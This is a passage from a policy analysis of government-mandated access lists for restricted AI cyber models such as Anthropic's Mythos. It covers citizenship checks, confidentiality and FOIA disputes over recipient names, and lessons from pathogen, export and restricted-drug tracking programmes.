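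The recipients know more about their employees, but the law limits how they can use that knowledge. US employers record on a federal form, the I-9, whether each new employee is a citizen, a permanent resident or another authorised worker. Immigration law bars them from using the form for most other purposes, so a bank could not simply search its I-9 files to find which staff should lose access to Mythos and would have to ask its employees again.

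US law lets employers ask about citizenship to comply with export rules, but they can be penalized for how they ask. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring and firing, except where another law requires it. In 2023, General Motors paid a $365,000 penalty to settle the Justice Department's claim that the company's export-compliance checks made unfair document demands of permanent residents.

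Developers face similar uncertainty about customers. A federal civil-rights law protects the right to make contracts, and courts disagree about whether it stops private companies from refusing people because they are not citizens. A developer has a good defence if it blocks foreign users under a government order, since the law required it, but a weaker defence if it collects everyone's citizenship in case an order comes.

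European privacy law is another obstacle, because it requires a company to have a legal basis for collecting personal data and to collect no more than it needs for its purpose. A duty under US law does not count as a "legal obligation" under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, so the company would need another basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on users. It might be able to show such an interest for a restricted cyber model with a few hundred users, but doing so would be much harder for a general-purpose product.

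Developers could ask each recipient to certify that only US persons will use its account, and would then hold one document per organisation instead of data on every user. This would move the work to the recipients. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised customers as well as developers to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish their AI users' nationality.

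Certification might have saved part of the Mythos 5 service in June, because Anthropic had at most a couple of hundred organisations to ask. Anthropic could not have collected and checked the answers in 90 minutes, but a week would probably have been enough for the recipients with small security teams. Certification would not have worked for Fable 5, whose customers included individuals with no employer to vouch for them.

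### What names cost and what nationality cost

The nationality rule and the short notice caused the June shutdown. Even a perfect list of recipients would not have prevented the shutdown once the order arrived. The rule also locked out any foreign Anthropic employees who might have helped fix the flaw that worried officials.

Developers had to do the work of preparing a list because the government demanded names. The delays and refusals resulted from what officials did with those names, and a government that only wanted to be notified could have avoided both.

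White House officials said that the delay in providing names had damaged their trust in Anthropic and led them to consider export controls before the flaw in Fable 5 came up. If so, a prompt and complete list might have made the nationality order less likely, and spending even the high-case $282,000 would look cheap by comparison.

The solution also relied on names. Officials approved the organisations in Annex A and exempted their foreign employees, accepting less certainty about individual users in exchange for a say over which employers had access. That was probably reasonable for a restricted model, since officials could examine each recipient individually.

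An accurate list also makes it possible to act against one recipient without shutting a model down for everyone. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that Anthropic argued in October for measures such as cutting off a specific customer, rather than switches that shut down whole models. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in the narrower measure, but it can offer that measure convincingly only if it knows who its customers are, including those who come through resellers.

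### Whether a developer should be able to answer promptly

The White House complained that the names came late, though a person close to Anthropic partly disputed the complaint. It implies that a developer able to choose its recipients should be able to name them promptly, but no official appears to have put it that way.

The officials have the better argument if the request is only for names. Commerce estimates 20 minutes per customer, so a list of 50 recipients would take about 17 hours, or little more than a day for two people. That estimate includes verifying each customer's identity, which Anthropic should already have done before granting access. If the list did take days, the delay was probably caused by something other than clerical work, such as a confidentiality clause, a legal review or confusion about which office should receive it.

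The argument is much weaker for other information. A developer that chose a bank as a partner did not choose the bank's analysts, and may not know that the bank's owners changed last month. BIS's September 2024 proposal would have given companies 30 days to answer detailed questions and another 14 to correct an incomplete answer. Those questions were about training and security, where a few weeks seldom matter, but 30 days is too long when a government suspects that a hostile state is currently using a model.

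A reasonable deadline would therefore depend on what officials ask for. A developer could name its direct recipients within one working day and provide details of owners, resellers' customers and numbers of users within a few weeks. If officials suspect a particular recipient, they could ask for everything about it at once, since the developer can investigate one company much faster than 150.

### Large and small developers

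Much of the cost is fixed, so small developers pay more per recipient. Under the assumptions of the high case above, a company with only 15 recipients would spend 800 hours, or $120,000. That is $8,000 per recipient, compared with $1,880 for the developer with 150. Checking recipients would take only 120 of the 800 hours, and the rest would go on designing and updating the procedure and preparing monthly lists.

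An authority could reduce this burden by letting small programmes report quarterly and promptly notify it of new recipients in between. The 15-recipient developer would then need 608 hours. Its programme's small size also helps, because the developer can phone every recipient in an afternoon and probably has fewer cloud platforms and resellers to reconcile.

A developer's size matters more when officials object. Anthropic and OpenAI could spare technical staff for talks in Washington, while a start-up might have to take its engineers off fixing its model. Anthropic could also keep selling its other models during the 18-day suspension. A company with one product would have had no sales, and might not have survived a longer suspension.

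Small developers have mostly avoided these problems so far because they do not have models as capable as Mythos. In its September 2024 proposal, BIS expected to cover only "well-resourced technology companies", since small ones could not afford enough computing power. But in its January proposal, Commerce found that about 99% of the resellers it might have to cover had fewer than 500 employees. If a government wanted access lists to include every reseller's customers, many of the companies doing the work could be small and have never developed a model.

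## Who should be allowed to see an access list?

At least one government office needs to see the names on an access list, because officials cannot otherwise judge whether a restricted model might reach a hostile state. Publishing the names is harder to justify while the model is still restricted, though the objections weaken once the model is on general sale. In 2026 the US administration kept both the names and the rules for choosing them from the public, although the usual reasons for secrecy apply to only some of the names and hardly to the rules.

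### What Anthropic published in April

Axios reported that Anthropic had named only 12 of the roughly 40 organisations that had access to Mythos Preview in April. That left about 70% unnamed, or nearly 80% by Anthropic's own count. One source told Axios that the National Security Agency (NSA) was among the unnamed organisations.

Anthropic named some of the organisations, including Apple and JPMorganChase, whose involvement was good publicity. It evidently did not consider every recipient's identity secret, and its reasons for withholding the other names may have varied.

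### Trade secrets and promises to partners

In US law, a customer list can be a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't have it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it private. A competitor with Anthropic's list would know which organisations have the budget and staff to use Mythos. But OpenAI could identify an obvious potential customer such as JPMorganChase without the list. The details beside each name, such as the access tier, the purpose and the number of users, would be more useful to a competitor than the name. Commercial secrecy is also a poor reason to withhold names from an agency that doesn't compete with the developer and can keep them private.

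Developers may also have promised their partners confidentiality. Anthropic does not appear to have published its Glasswing agreements, so what it promised is unclear. Confidentiality clauses commonly let a company disclose whatever the law requires, which would allow it to answer a subpoena. They may not allow it to answer a voluntary request, because it could lawfully refuse. A developer could therefore find it harder to comply with a voluntary request, which the administration says it prefers, than with a binding order.

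The access terms should allow the developer to name the recipient to specified authorities. Recipients that object can decline the model. Existing promises of confidentiality might justify a few days' delay while the developer asks its partners for consent, but they don't justify withholding the names from officials indefinitely.

### Whether a list would help attackers

Attackers with an access list could avoid the organisations on it and attack others, which have probably fixed fewer of their security flaws. This would not narrow their search much, because a list of 200 leaves out nearly every organisation in the world.

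A greater danger is that attackers would target recipients to steal their logins or their records of unrepaired flaws. A large bank is already a target and has staff to defend it, but a small contractor might attract capable attackers for the first time if they learned it could use Mythos.

The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April provides little evidence either way, because it began on the day Anthropic announced the programme and so probably didn't depend on a published list of partners. The argument is plausible enough to justify withholding the names of small recipients and contractors, but it is much weaker for a company like Cisco, whose participation is already public. Attackers might also want a government office's copy of the list, especially if the office held several developers' lists.

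### Government users

An intelligence agency has reasons to hide which tools it uses. An adversary who knew that the NSA relied on Mythos could study the model's weaknesses or guess which flaws the agency was likely to find. US law already protects this kind of information. A 1959 statute shields the NSA's activities from disclosure, and another law requires the Director of National Intelligence to protect "intelligence sources and methods". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. DOJ* (2024) reports that a federal judge accepted the second law as grounds for the FBI to withhold records from the public.

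In the NSA's case, secrecy also hid an inconsistency. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was arguing in court that using Anthropic's tools threatened national security, but two sources told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos, and one said that others in the department were too. The public had a legitimate interest in knowing this, whichever side was right about the risk.

British intelligence agencies have acknowledged their access to Mythos, which suggests that an agency can sometimes disclose that it has a model without revealing how it uses it. The case for secrecy is weaker for civilian departments, such as a treasury that scans its own payment systems. A published list could name those departments and group the rest under an entry such as "one or more intelligence agencies".

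### What officials, excluded firms and the public could learn

Officials need names rather than a total so that they can apply what they know about a particular recipient, such as SK Telecom. This is a reason to give names to officials with access to intelligence, but not to everyone. It also does not settle which officials should have them. In September, a month after the administration completed its voluntary framework, Axios' sources said it was still unclear who in the process has access to the models or reviews them.

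After Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for the organisations in Annex A, John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told reporters, "No one knows how these companies are picked and why everyone else is excluded." He said this put too much power in the government's hands and raised questions about the rule of law, The Indian Express reported.

Companies left off an access list can be at a commercial disadvantage. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that the June executive order could create a tiered system in which some companies get the most capable models early. A bank that can scan its software months before its competitors may avoid a costly breach. A security company with early access may win customers from one without it.

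But publishing Annex A would not fully answer Coleman's complaint. To contest its exclusion, a bank needs to know the criteria and why it failed to meet them. Competitors' names would help it argue that officials had applied the criteria inconsistently, but only if it knew the criteria. Officials can publish general criteria, such as whether an organisation runs critical infrastructure, without exposing anybody's defences. They could therefore meet much of the complaint without publishing any names.

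Detecting favouritism does require knowing the names of those with access. The non-profit Protect Democracy fears that officials could reward friendly companies and punish others. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch now chooses which customers get access, with no oversight from Congress or the public. He cites the administration's past pressure on companies as a reason not to assume it is acting in good faith. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer on the case, called secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" in an email quoted in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

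The point of both statements is that outsiders could not tell whether a recipient got access as a political favour, though neither identifies one that did. A journalist who had the names could compare them with lists of political donors or government contractors.

Developers can also have favourites. Anthropic gave access to Amazon, its largest investor, though it may have had good security reasons, since much of the internet runs on Amazon's servers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that AI companies increasingly control who can use strategically important technology, and that their commercial incentives may conflict with public goals.

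An access list records only the successful applicants, however. To find out whether officials treated similar organisations differently, an investigator would also need the names of those they refused, such as the 70 or so that the White House opposed in the spring. Publishing those names could damage the organisations, because readers may assume that a refused company is a security risk. A confidential review by an independent auditor would be better for this purpose than publication.

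### The framework that the White House did not publish

The White House has also declined to publish its August framework for reviewing advanced models, which might show how officials choose trusted partners. The June executive order classified the test of models' cyber abilities and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework. When Axios asked about publishing it, a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That reply explains why the administration thought it could keep the framework private, but gives no reason for doing so.

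The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that defenders of the decision cited national security and the document's evolving nature. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the White House has also argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret because security tests may contain classified information. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons (*White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*).

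National security is a good reason to hide the test, since a hostile state could learn from it which abilities worry the US most. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told the Daily Signal that he accepted this point but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". The fact that the document is still changing is a weaker reason for secrecy, because officials could publish the current version with a date and replace it later. A Semafor columnist offered a more innocent explanation, that the government does not yet have much of a process to hide.

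Secrecy may also undermine the framework. Semafor reported that some in the industry worried that unbriefed companies would stay out because they knew too little about it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, while officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Smaller developers told Nolan they feared customers would come to prefer "government-approved" models. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling".

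### The lawsuit over the trusted partners' names

Protect Democracy asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September. By mid-September the White House science office had produced 132 pages, almost all of them redacted, according to Marcus. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including those that identify the trusted partners.

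On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter and index of the documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, which came despite an agreement between the two sides in September.

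Of the 30 withheld records, 28 are messages sent to AI developers between 25 June and 17 September that identify partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. According to the index, officials took those names from confidential customer lists the developers had submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. This is the clearest official evidence that developers have been giving the government access lists and that officials clear names from them. The dates show that the practice continued after the administration completed the framework.

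The other two records are a draft executive order and the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld the framework partly as classified information, although the official's remark in August had suggested that at least some of it was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or they may be relying on a few passages about the classified threshold. If only those passages are classified, they would normally have to release the rest unless another exemption applied. They also claimed an exemption that protects internal deliberations, which is hard to reconcile with having gone through the framework with outside companies. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims by early November.

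### How US law protects a submitted list

The protection depends on how the government got the list. The strongest rule covers information that Commerce obtains through export control. Under section 4820(h) of the Export Control Reform Act, the department must not release licence applications, related records or evidence from investigations to the public unless the Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. The rule would probably cover the government's copy of Annex A, but it does not stop a developer from publishing its own copy.

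The same section requires Commerce to give the information to a congressional committee responsible for export controls if the committee's chairman or senior minority member asks for it. The committee may not disclose confidential material unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, could therefore have asked for Annex A himself, without a subpoena. The Act also directs agencies to share information relevant to enforcement with other agencies that enforce export controls.

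This rule does not cover a list that a developer voluntarily gives to a White House office. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. The Act covers the sources of a company's income, which a list of paying customers reveals. But lawyers generally don't read it as barring agencies from sharing information with each other, and it does not limit how an agency uses a list internally. An official who received names for a security review might pass them to colleagues who award contracts.

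When members of the public request a voluntarily submitted list, its main protection is Exemption 4 of FOIA, which covers confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court broadened that exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. Lower courts had generally required a company to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

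The ruling helps developers, but it leaves several questions open for an access list:

- **Whether a promise is necessary.** The court did not decide whether information still qualifies if the government gave no assurance of privacy. The June order calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure protections when the government gets access to a model, as Ropes & Gray explains. Whether officials promise the same for partners' names depends on the unpublished framework.
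- **Names that are already public.** Anthropic cannot claim that it keeps the identities of its 12 announced Glasswing participants private.
- **Names that officials approved.** Exemption 4 covers information obtained from outside the government. In 2010 a federal appeals court in New York refused to apply it to records of which banks had received emergency loans, because the Federal Reserve had generated that information itself by making the loans. Protect Democracy could similarly argue that a decision to clear a partner is the government's own information. The government's answer is that the names came from confidential customer lists.
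- **Harm.** Agencies must also foresee harm from disclosure, unless another law prohibits it, a rule that Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) invokes. Courts have not settled how much harm is enough after *Argus Leader*.

The government also relied on Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute protects. It cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defensive measures that companies share with the government. A customer list does not obviously fit either category, though officials might argue that naming the users of a defensive tool reveals something about those users' defences.

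FOIA exemptions do not authorise an agency to withhold an access list from Congress, but outside export law, a committee may have to negotiate or issue a subpoena to get one. A judge in a private lawsuit can also order disclosure, usually with limits on who may read the document. Under a 1987 executive order, agencies generally notify the company that submitted confidential business information before they release it. The developer would get that notice for an access list, so a recipient named on the list might not hear about the release unless the developer passes on the warning.

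### The EU AI Act's confidentiality rule

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. These limits on collecting and keeping data go further than the US confidentiality laws. An official who wanted every recipient's name would have to explain why a sample or a total count was not enough.

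The article still lets the Commission and the member states exchange information, and it does not specify how many national authorities could see a given list. The Commission and the member states may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee enough protection. The public can request the Commission's documents under a separate law, which protects commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission decides on each request, and the courts can review its decision.

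### Four ways to disclose a list

| Arrangement | What it reveals | Who learns it | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Every recipient's name | Everyone, including competitors and attackers | The reasons for each choice and the names of refused applicants |
| Totals by sector and country | How widely access is spread | Everyone | Names, unless a category is very small |
| Names to one agency | Every name and any other details the agency requests | The agency, and any other agencies or committees it shares with | Names, from the public |
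| Inspection on the developer's premises | Every name, during the visit | The inspectors | Names, from everyone else, including other officials |

*Full publication* is the only one of the four options that lets excluded firms and journalists check individual names. It also exposes small recipients to the greatest risk, though delaying publication would reduce it. The 20 or so companies that got GPT-5.6 in the June preview had nothing unusual for attackers to steal once the model went on general sale in July. Some of the 28 withheld messages probably concern those companies, since the messages date from the day before the preview began. Publishing the companies' names now would let outsiders look for favouritism with little risk to security.

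*Totals* would show whether rural hospitals had received any of the access that the June order promised to encourage. Anthropic published rough totals when it announced its June expansion. But a detailed table could reveal individual recipients. Dividing the 150 or so new organisations among 15 countries and eight sectors would create 120 categories with an average of 1.25 organisations each. A figure of one for South Korean telecommunications would narrow the recipient to a handful of companies. The developer should merge small categories until each has at least five members, for example by reporting "East Asia" instead of "South Korea".

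*Names to one agency* would give officials what they need and make clear whom a developer must notify. Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", Nolan reported. A civilian agency would still need help from intelligence agencies to recognise a buyer hiding its identity.

This arrangement does not guarantee secrecy. SK Telecom's name became public after officials spoke anonymously to reporters, and the carrier could not examine the claims against it. An agency should therefore log who opens the list. It should also let each recipient see and correct its own entry, since this would reveal nothing about the others.

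*Inspection on the developer's premises* generally leaves no government record of the list for anyone to request under FOIA or steal from an agency's computers, provided officials take no copy. But officials cannot easily compare the names with classified intelligence there, and Congress would have little to examine if someone later accused those officials of favouritism. Inspection therefore suits an occasional audit better than it suits deciding who gets access.

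While a model is still restricted, the best arrangement is probably for the developer to give one agency the names of those with access and to publish totals and selection criteria. The agency would also need to keep the names of refused applicants, so that an inspector general or Congress's Government Accountability Office could compare similar organisations that got different answers. The Export Control Reform Act specifies that its confidentiality rule does not authorise withholding information from that office, but no equivalent provision covers a list submitted under the voluntary framework.

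## What can be learned from industries that already track who holds dangerous materials?

US systems for controlling pathogens, sensitive technology and high-risk drugs show that an authority can keep a current list of several thousand approved people. The most common failure is poor record-keeping, and even a correct list does not stop an approved user from breaking the rules.

### The Federal Select Agent Program

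*Select agents* are pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and ricin, that could do severe harm to people, animals or crops. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly regulate the US laboratories that hold them.

The US system for tracking dangerous pathogens grew out of a 1995 case. Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by post, using a forged letterhead that presented his home as a laboratory. The supplier became suspicious only when Harris phoned to complain about slow delivery, according to *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015). From 1997, laboratories that sent or received listed pathogens had to register with the CDC.

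After someone mailed anthrax spores to several US addresses in 2001, the FBI asked the CDC for a list of every laboratory that had the bacteria. The list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had held anthrax for years without shipping or receiving any had never had to register. In 2002, Congress extended the registration requirement to laboratories that possessed anthrax without transferring it. A developer that reported only new grants of access would likewise omit everyone who already had access.

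A laboratory must now list in its application its agents, the people who will handle them, the work they will do and the rooms they will use. Officials inspect the site before they issue a certificate, which lasts up to three years. An FBI unit separately checks each person's records for disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal conviction or being in the country unlawfully, and this clearance lasts three years. Each laboratory must appoint a responsible official who answers for its compliance.

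At the end of 2024 the register covered 230 organisations and 8,902 people, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report. Officials carried out 196 inspections that year. They granted 4,210 approvals and refused 18 people, four of whom appealed and lost. A restricted AI programme could involve a similar number of people, if a security chief's April estimate that thousands could access Mythos was right. Clearing each person individually would therefore be possible, though US records would contain little about a recipient's staff in Seoul or London.

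Laboratories update much of their entry online themselves, but officials must approve some changes. They approved 960 in 2024, about 83% of which concerned the laboratory's research objectives. If recipients of restricted models change their plans as often, a developer that records each recipient's purpose only once will soon have an inaccurate list.

A laboratory must report any theft, loss or release at once. Officials can agree a plan of corrections with it, suspend or revoke its registration, refer it for possible fines, or alert the FBI. In 2024 they suspended or revoked no registrations, and referred one laboratory over its inventory and records. Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses that year. In one case the laboratory recovered the missing material, and the other eight were record-keeping errors, such as using up a sample without updating the inventory. Morse reports similar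 results for 2004 to 2010, when only one of 88 reported losses was confirmed. Laboratories made 3,412 transfers to one another in that period.

These figures are reassuring only if the laboratories would have noticed a theft. In a 2017 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), experts said that counting vials did little to prevent theft, because someone could take a small amount from a vial and grow more. Some laboratories also complained that inspectors spent time checking that "Rob" in one record was the same person as "Robert" in another.

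### Unlisted vials and live anthrax

In 2009, the Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, discovered how incomplete its inventory was. It was already under scrutiny because the FBI had accused one of its researchers, Bruce Ivins, of sending the anthrax letters. Ivins killed himself during the investigation, so no court tested the accusation. If the accusation was right, the attacker had legitimate access through his job.

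In a spot check, inspectors found 20 samples of a virus in a box that should have held 16, Discover reported. FAS's *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research* explains that the laboratory had been looking for every item in its database, while the Army wanted every item in the freezers to be in the database. (An auditor would call the Army's version a completeness test.)

An Army laboratory suspended most of its work with select agents (regulated pathogens and toxins) and searched 335 refrigerators and freezers, according to CIDRAP's *Army lab inventoried, suspected plague in Libya, food safety bill advances* (2009). Staff found more than 9,200 unrecorded vials, which brought the total to about 13% more than the inventory showed. CBS News' *9,200 Uncounted Vials Found At Army Lab* reports that most came from researchers who had retired or moved on. The laboratory's commander blamed transcription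 errors and a failure to reassign samples when employees left, according to Scientific American's *Army anthrax lab suspends research to inventory its germs*. The equivalent for an AI model is an account that stays active after the employee who opened it leaves.

In a more worrying case, the Defense Department discovered in May 2015 that one of its laboratories had sent live anthrax to nearly 200 others over 12 years, GAO told Congress. The sender believed it had killed the bacteria, a step called *inactivation*, after which the usual controls no longer apply. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that nobody knew how many incidents of incomplete inactivation had occurred between 2003 and 2015.

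Fable's classifiers play a similar role for Anthropic. If they fail, people outside the Mythos access list have the restricted abilities, much as the laboratories that received live anthrax had a controlled pathogen. Checking the list more carefully would not reveal such a failure, so someone also has to keep testing the classifiers.

### What the pathogen controls cost

GAO reports that in fiscal year 2016 the CDC spent about $21 million on its part of the programme and the Department of Agriculture spent about $5.5 million. That is about $96,000 for each of the 276 laboratories registered at the end of that year, excluding the laboratories' own costs. The high estimate for an AI access list of 150 recipients was $1,880 per recipient. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that regular visits to recipients would cost far more than maintaining the list.

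Delays were a serious problem in 2016. The CDC took between 4 and 224 business days to issue its inspection reports and missed its 30-day target for 27% of them. Simple changes to a registration took weeks or months, and adding a new laboratory space could take more than a year. One laboratory lost a research grant while it waited.

Officials have since become much faster. They met the 30-day target for every inspection report from 2022 to 2024 and for 88% in 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. A 43-day lapse in government funding caused 19 of the 20 late reports that year. An AI developer that had to wait for official approval would risk similar delays whenever Congress failed to pass a budget.

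The effect on research is harder to measure. A study by Dias and colleagues, which Morse summarises, counted research papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | −82% |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | −57% |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which the rules do not cover | 26 | 17 | −35% |

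The decline for the uncontrolled organism suggests that research was getting more expensive even without the rules. Funding for anthrax and Ebola research also rose sharply after 2001, and the total number of papers increased. Morse warns that the study did not separate the cost of the rules from other costs, such as animal experiments. The rules probably made research more expensive, but by less than the drop from 17 papers to 3 suggests.

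Most researchers in one survey accepted the controls on dangerous biological agents, and 93.4% agreed that the government should regulate them. Many had objected to applying the same rules to every agent on the list. In 2012, officials moved 13 agents into a top tier with stricter security, such as three physical barriers and continuing checks on staff.

### The validated end-user programme

Since 2007, the Commerce Department's validated end-user programme has let approved companies in China, and later India, receive specified US technology without a separate licence for each shipment. A committee from several departments approves each company, its sites and the items it may receive. Exporters report their shipments to Commerce each year. The companies agree to periodic reviews of their records and to visits by US officials, but Commerce does not have to check the goods after delivery, according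 to eWeek's *GAO Seeks Suspension of High-Tech Export Program*. If a company breaks the conditions, Commerce can withdraw its approval and apply the usual export penalties.

The programme looked likely to save a lot of paperwork. The first five companies in it accounted for about 18% of licensed US exports to China in 2006, according to the law firm Barnes Richardson.

In its 2008 audit, GAO found that Commerce had no agreement with China on visits under the programme, although the department considered the visits critical. GAO described Commerce's own procedures for the visits as still in draft. FreightWaves' *GAO calls on Commerce to suspend VEU program* adds that China had asked for a halt to new approvals until the two governments agreed terms. By June 2008, only one of the three approved semiconductor companies had received anything under the programme.

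That December, The Washington Times (2008) reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule to suspend the scheme, but the scheme continued. The department disputed the article in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Statement of Under Secretary of Commerce Mario Mancuso* (2008), which says the scheme covered goods with civilian uses and gave nobody "strategic military equipment".

An approval can also go out of date. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC was one of the first five companies approved, but in December 2020 Commerce put it on the Entity List, citing links to China's military. In August 2025 the department withdrew approvals for several foreign-owned chip plants in China, including those of SK hynix, the South Korean company that later received Mythos. It gave the companies 120 days' notice, whereas Anthropic had a few hours at most in June 2026.

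Visits would also be a problem for restricted models, because some recipients are abroad. A contract can give Anthropic the right to inspect a recipient's systems, but US officials would usually need the host government's consent to inspect them. The programme also set a precedent for access lists in October 2024, when Commerce opened it to foreign data centres that buy advanced AI chips and asked applicants to list their current and potential customers.

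### Restricted drugs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a manufacturer to run a safety programme as a condition of selling a high-risk drug. Under a 2007 law, the strictest programmes limit who may prescribe, dispense and take the drug. The manufacturer keeps the lists of who is approved, and the FDA reviews its reports. This is close to the position of a developer with a restricted model.

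The best-known programme, iPLEDGE, covers isotretinoin, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects. Prescribers, pharmacies and patients must all enrol. Patients who could become pregnant need a negative pregnancy test each month, and the pharmacy must get authorisation from a central database before it dispenses the next month's supply. The programme can remove a prescriber or pharmacy that breaks the rules. If a manufacturer fails to run its programme properly, the FDA can fine it up to $250,000 per violation and $1 million in one proceeding, or more if the failure continues.

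Even these detailed checks seem to have had a modest effect. Shin and colleagues (2011) studied 9,912 courses of isotretinoin in a large California health system and found 29 pregnancies exposed to the drug. The rate was 3.11 per 1,000 courses under the previous, looser programme and 2.67 under iPLEDGE, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A database can show that a patient took a pregnancy test, but not what she will do afterwards.

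Fentanyl products for cancer pain provide stronger evidence that approved users break the rules. Prescribers and pharmacies had to enrol in a programme meant to limit the products to patients already used to strong opioids, because the products can kill anyone else. Rollman and colleagues (2019), using FDA documents, reported that between about 35% and 55% of the patients who received the products were not already used to strong opioids. The programme identified the prescribers but did not stop them from prescribing to the wrong patients.

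The FDA's supervision has had gaps too. In 2013 the health department's inspector general examined 49 of the manufacturers' assessments and found that nearly half lacked information the FDA had asked for. The agency had judged only seven of the 49 programmes to be meeting all their goals.

Central databases can also cut off legitimate users. When iPLEDGE moved to a new website in December 2021, many patients, doctors and pharmacists could not log in, and some patients missed treatment. A month earlier, the FDA had let pharmacists dispense clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, without the usual authorisation because its database had similar problems. The agency ended the clozapine programme in 2025 after concluding that it was no longer necessary. An AI developer that checks a live register before every session would need a similar exception for when the register fails, particularly if hospitals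 or power companies rely on the model.

Some manufacturers also used the distribution limits as a reason not to sell samples to generic drug makers, who needed them for testing. In 2019, Congress gave generic drug makers a right to sue over such refusals. An AI developer could likewise cite safety to refuse a competitor access to a restricted model.

### The systems compared

| | Select agents | Validated end-users | Restricted drugs |
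|---|---|---|---|
| Who is on the list | Laboratories and each person with access | Foreign companies, their sites and eligible items | Depending on the drug, prescribers, pharmacies and patients |
| Who checks | CDC, Department of Agriculture and FBI | A committee of several departments, then Commerce | The manufacturer, under FDA review |
| How often | Renewal every three years, with inspections in between | Annual exporter reports; visits at officials' discretion | Before each monthly supply, for isotretinoin |
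| What a breach can trigger | Corrections, suspension, revocation, fines or an FBI inquiry | Loss of approval and export penalties | Removal from the programme; fines for the manufacturer |
| Main weakness in the evidence | Inventories that do not match the freezers | Visits that need a foreign government's consent | Approved users who ignore the conditions |

### How far the comparison holds

A pharmacist can count pills, but a patient who has finished a course of isotretinoin has none left to return. Pathogens are harder to count because they multiply. Model weights are similar, since anyone with one copy can make more. The freezer searches at Fort Detrick suggest how difficult it would be to account for leaked weights.

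Remote access to a model is easier to track and control than dangerous materials, because the developer can close an account and search its access log for recipients it has forgotten.

Information the recipient learned from the model is much harder to control. A laboratory that leaves the select agent register must prove that it has destroyed its stocks or transferred them to another registered laboratory. After Anthropic closed SK Telecom's account, the carrier could still have kept any reports of software flaws it had saved. Anthropic could ask a former recipient to certify that it had deleted such reports, but could not verify that no copies remained.

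A better exit rule would therefore require the recipient to list the unrepaired flaws it had found and report them to the software's maintainers. Once the maintainers fix a flaw and users install the update, the old report is of little use to an attacker. This would not work for every output, because someone who used a model to learn a general method of attack would still know it after the flaws were patched.

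Several practices would still work for AI. An access list should cover everyone who has access, however long ago they received it, and each recipient should appoint one official who is responsible for its users. A recipient should have to report a stolen login immediately, as a laboratory reports a missing vial. Approvals should expire, though three years is too long for AI. Anthropic released Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 within about seven months in 2026, so it would make more sense to review each recipient when it moves to a new model, or at least once a year.

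The monthly drug authorisation suggests another approach, which is to tie permission to a task as well as a person. A bank could get access for 30 days to test its own payment system, after which it would have to renew that access. This would fit Anthropic's highest tier, Specialized Access. Teams that look for flaws every day would find the renewals tiresome, and might describe their work so broadly that the limit no longer restricted them.

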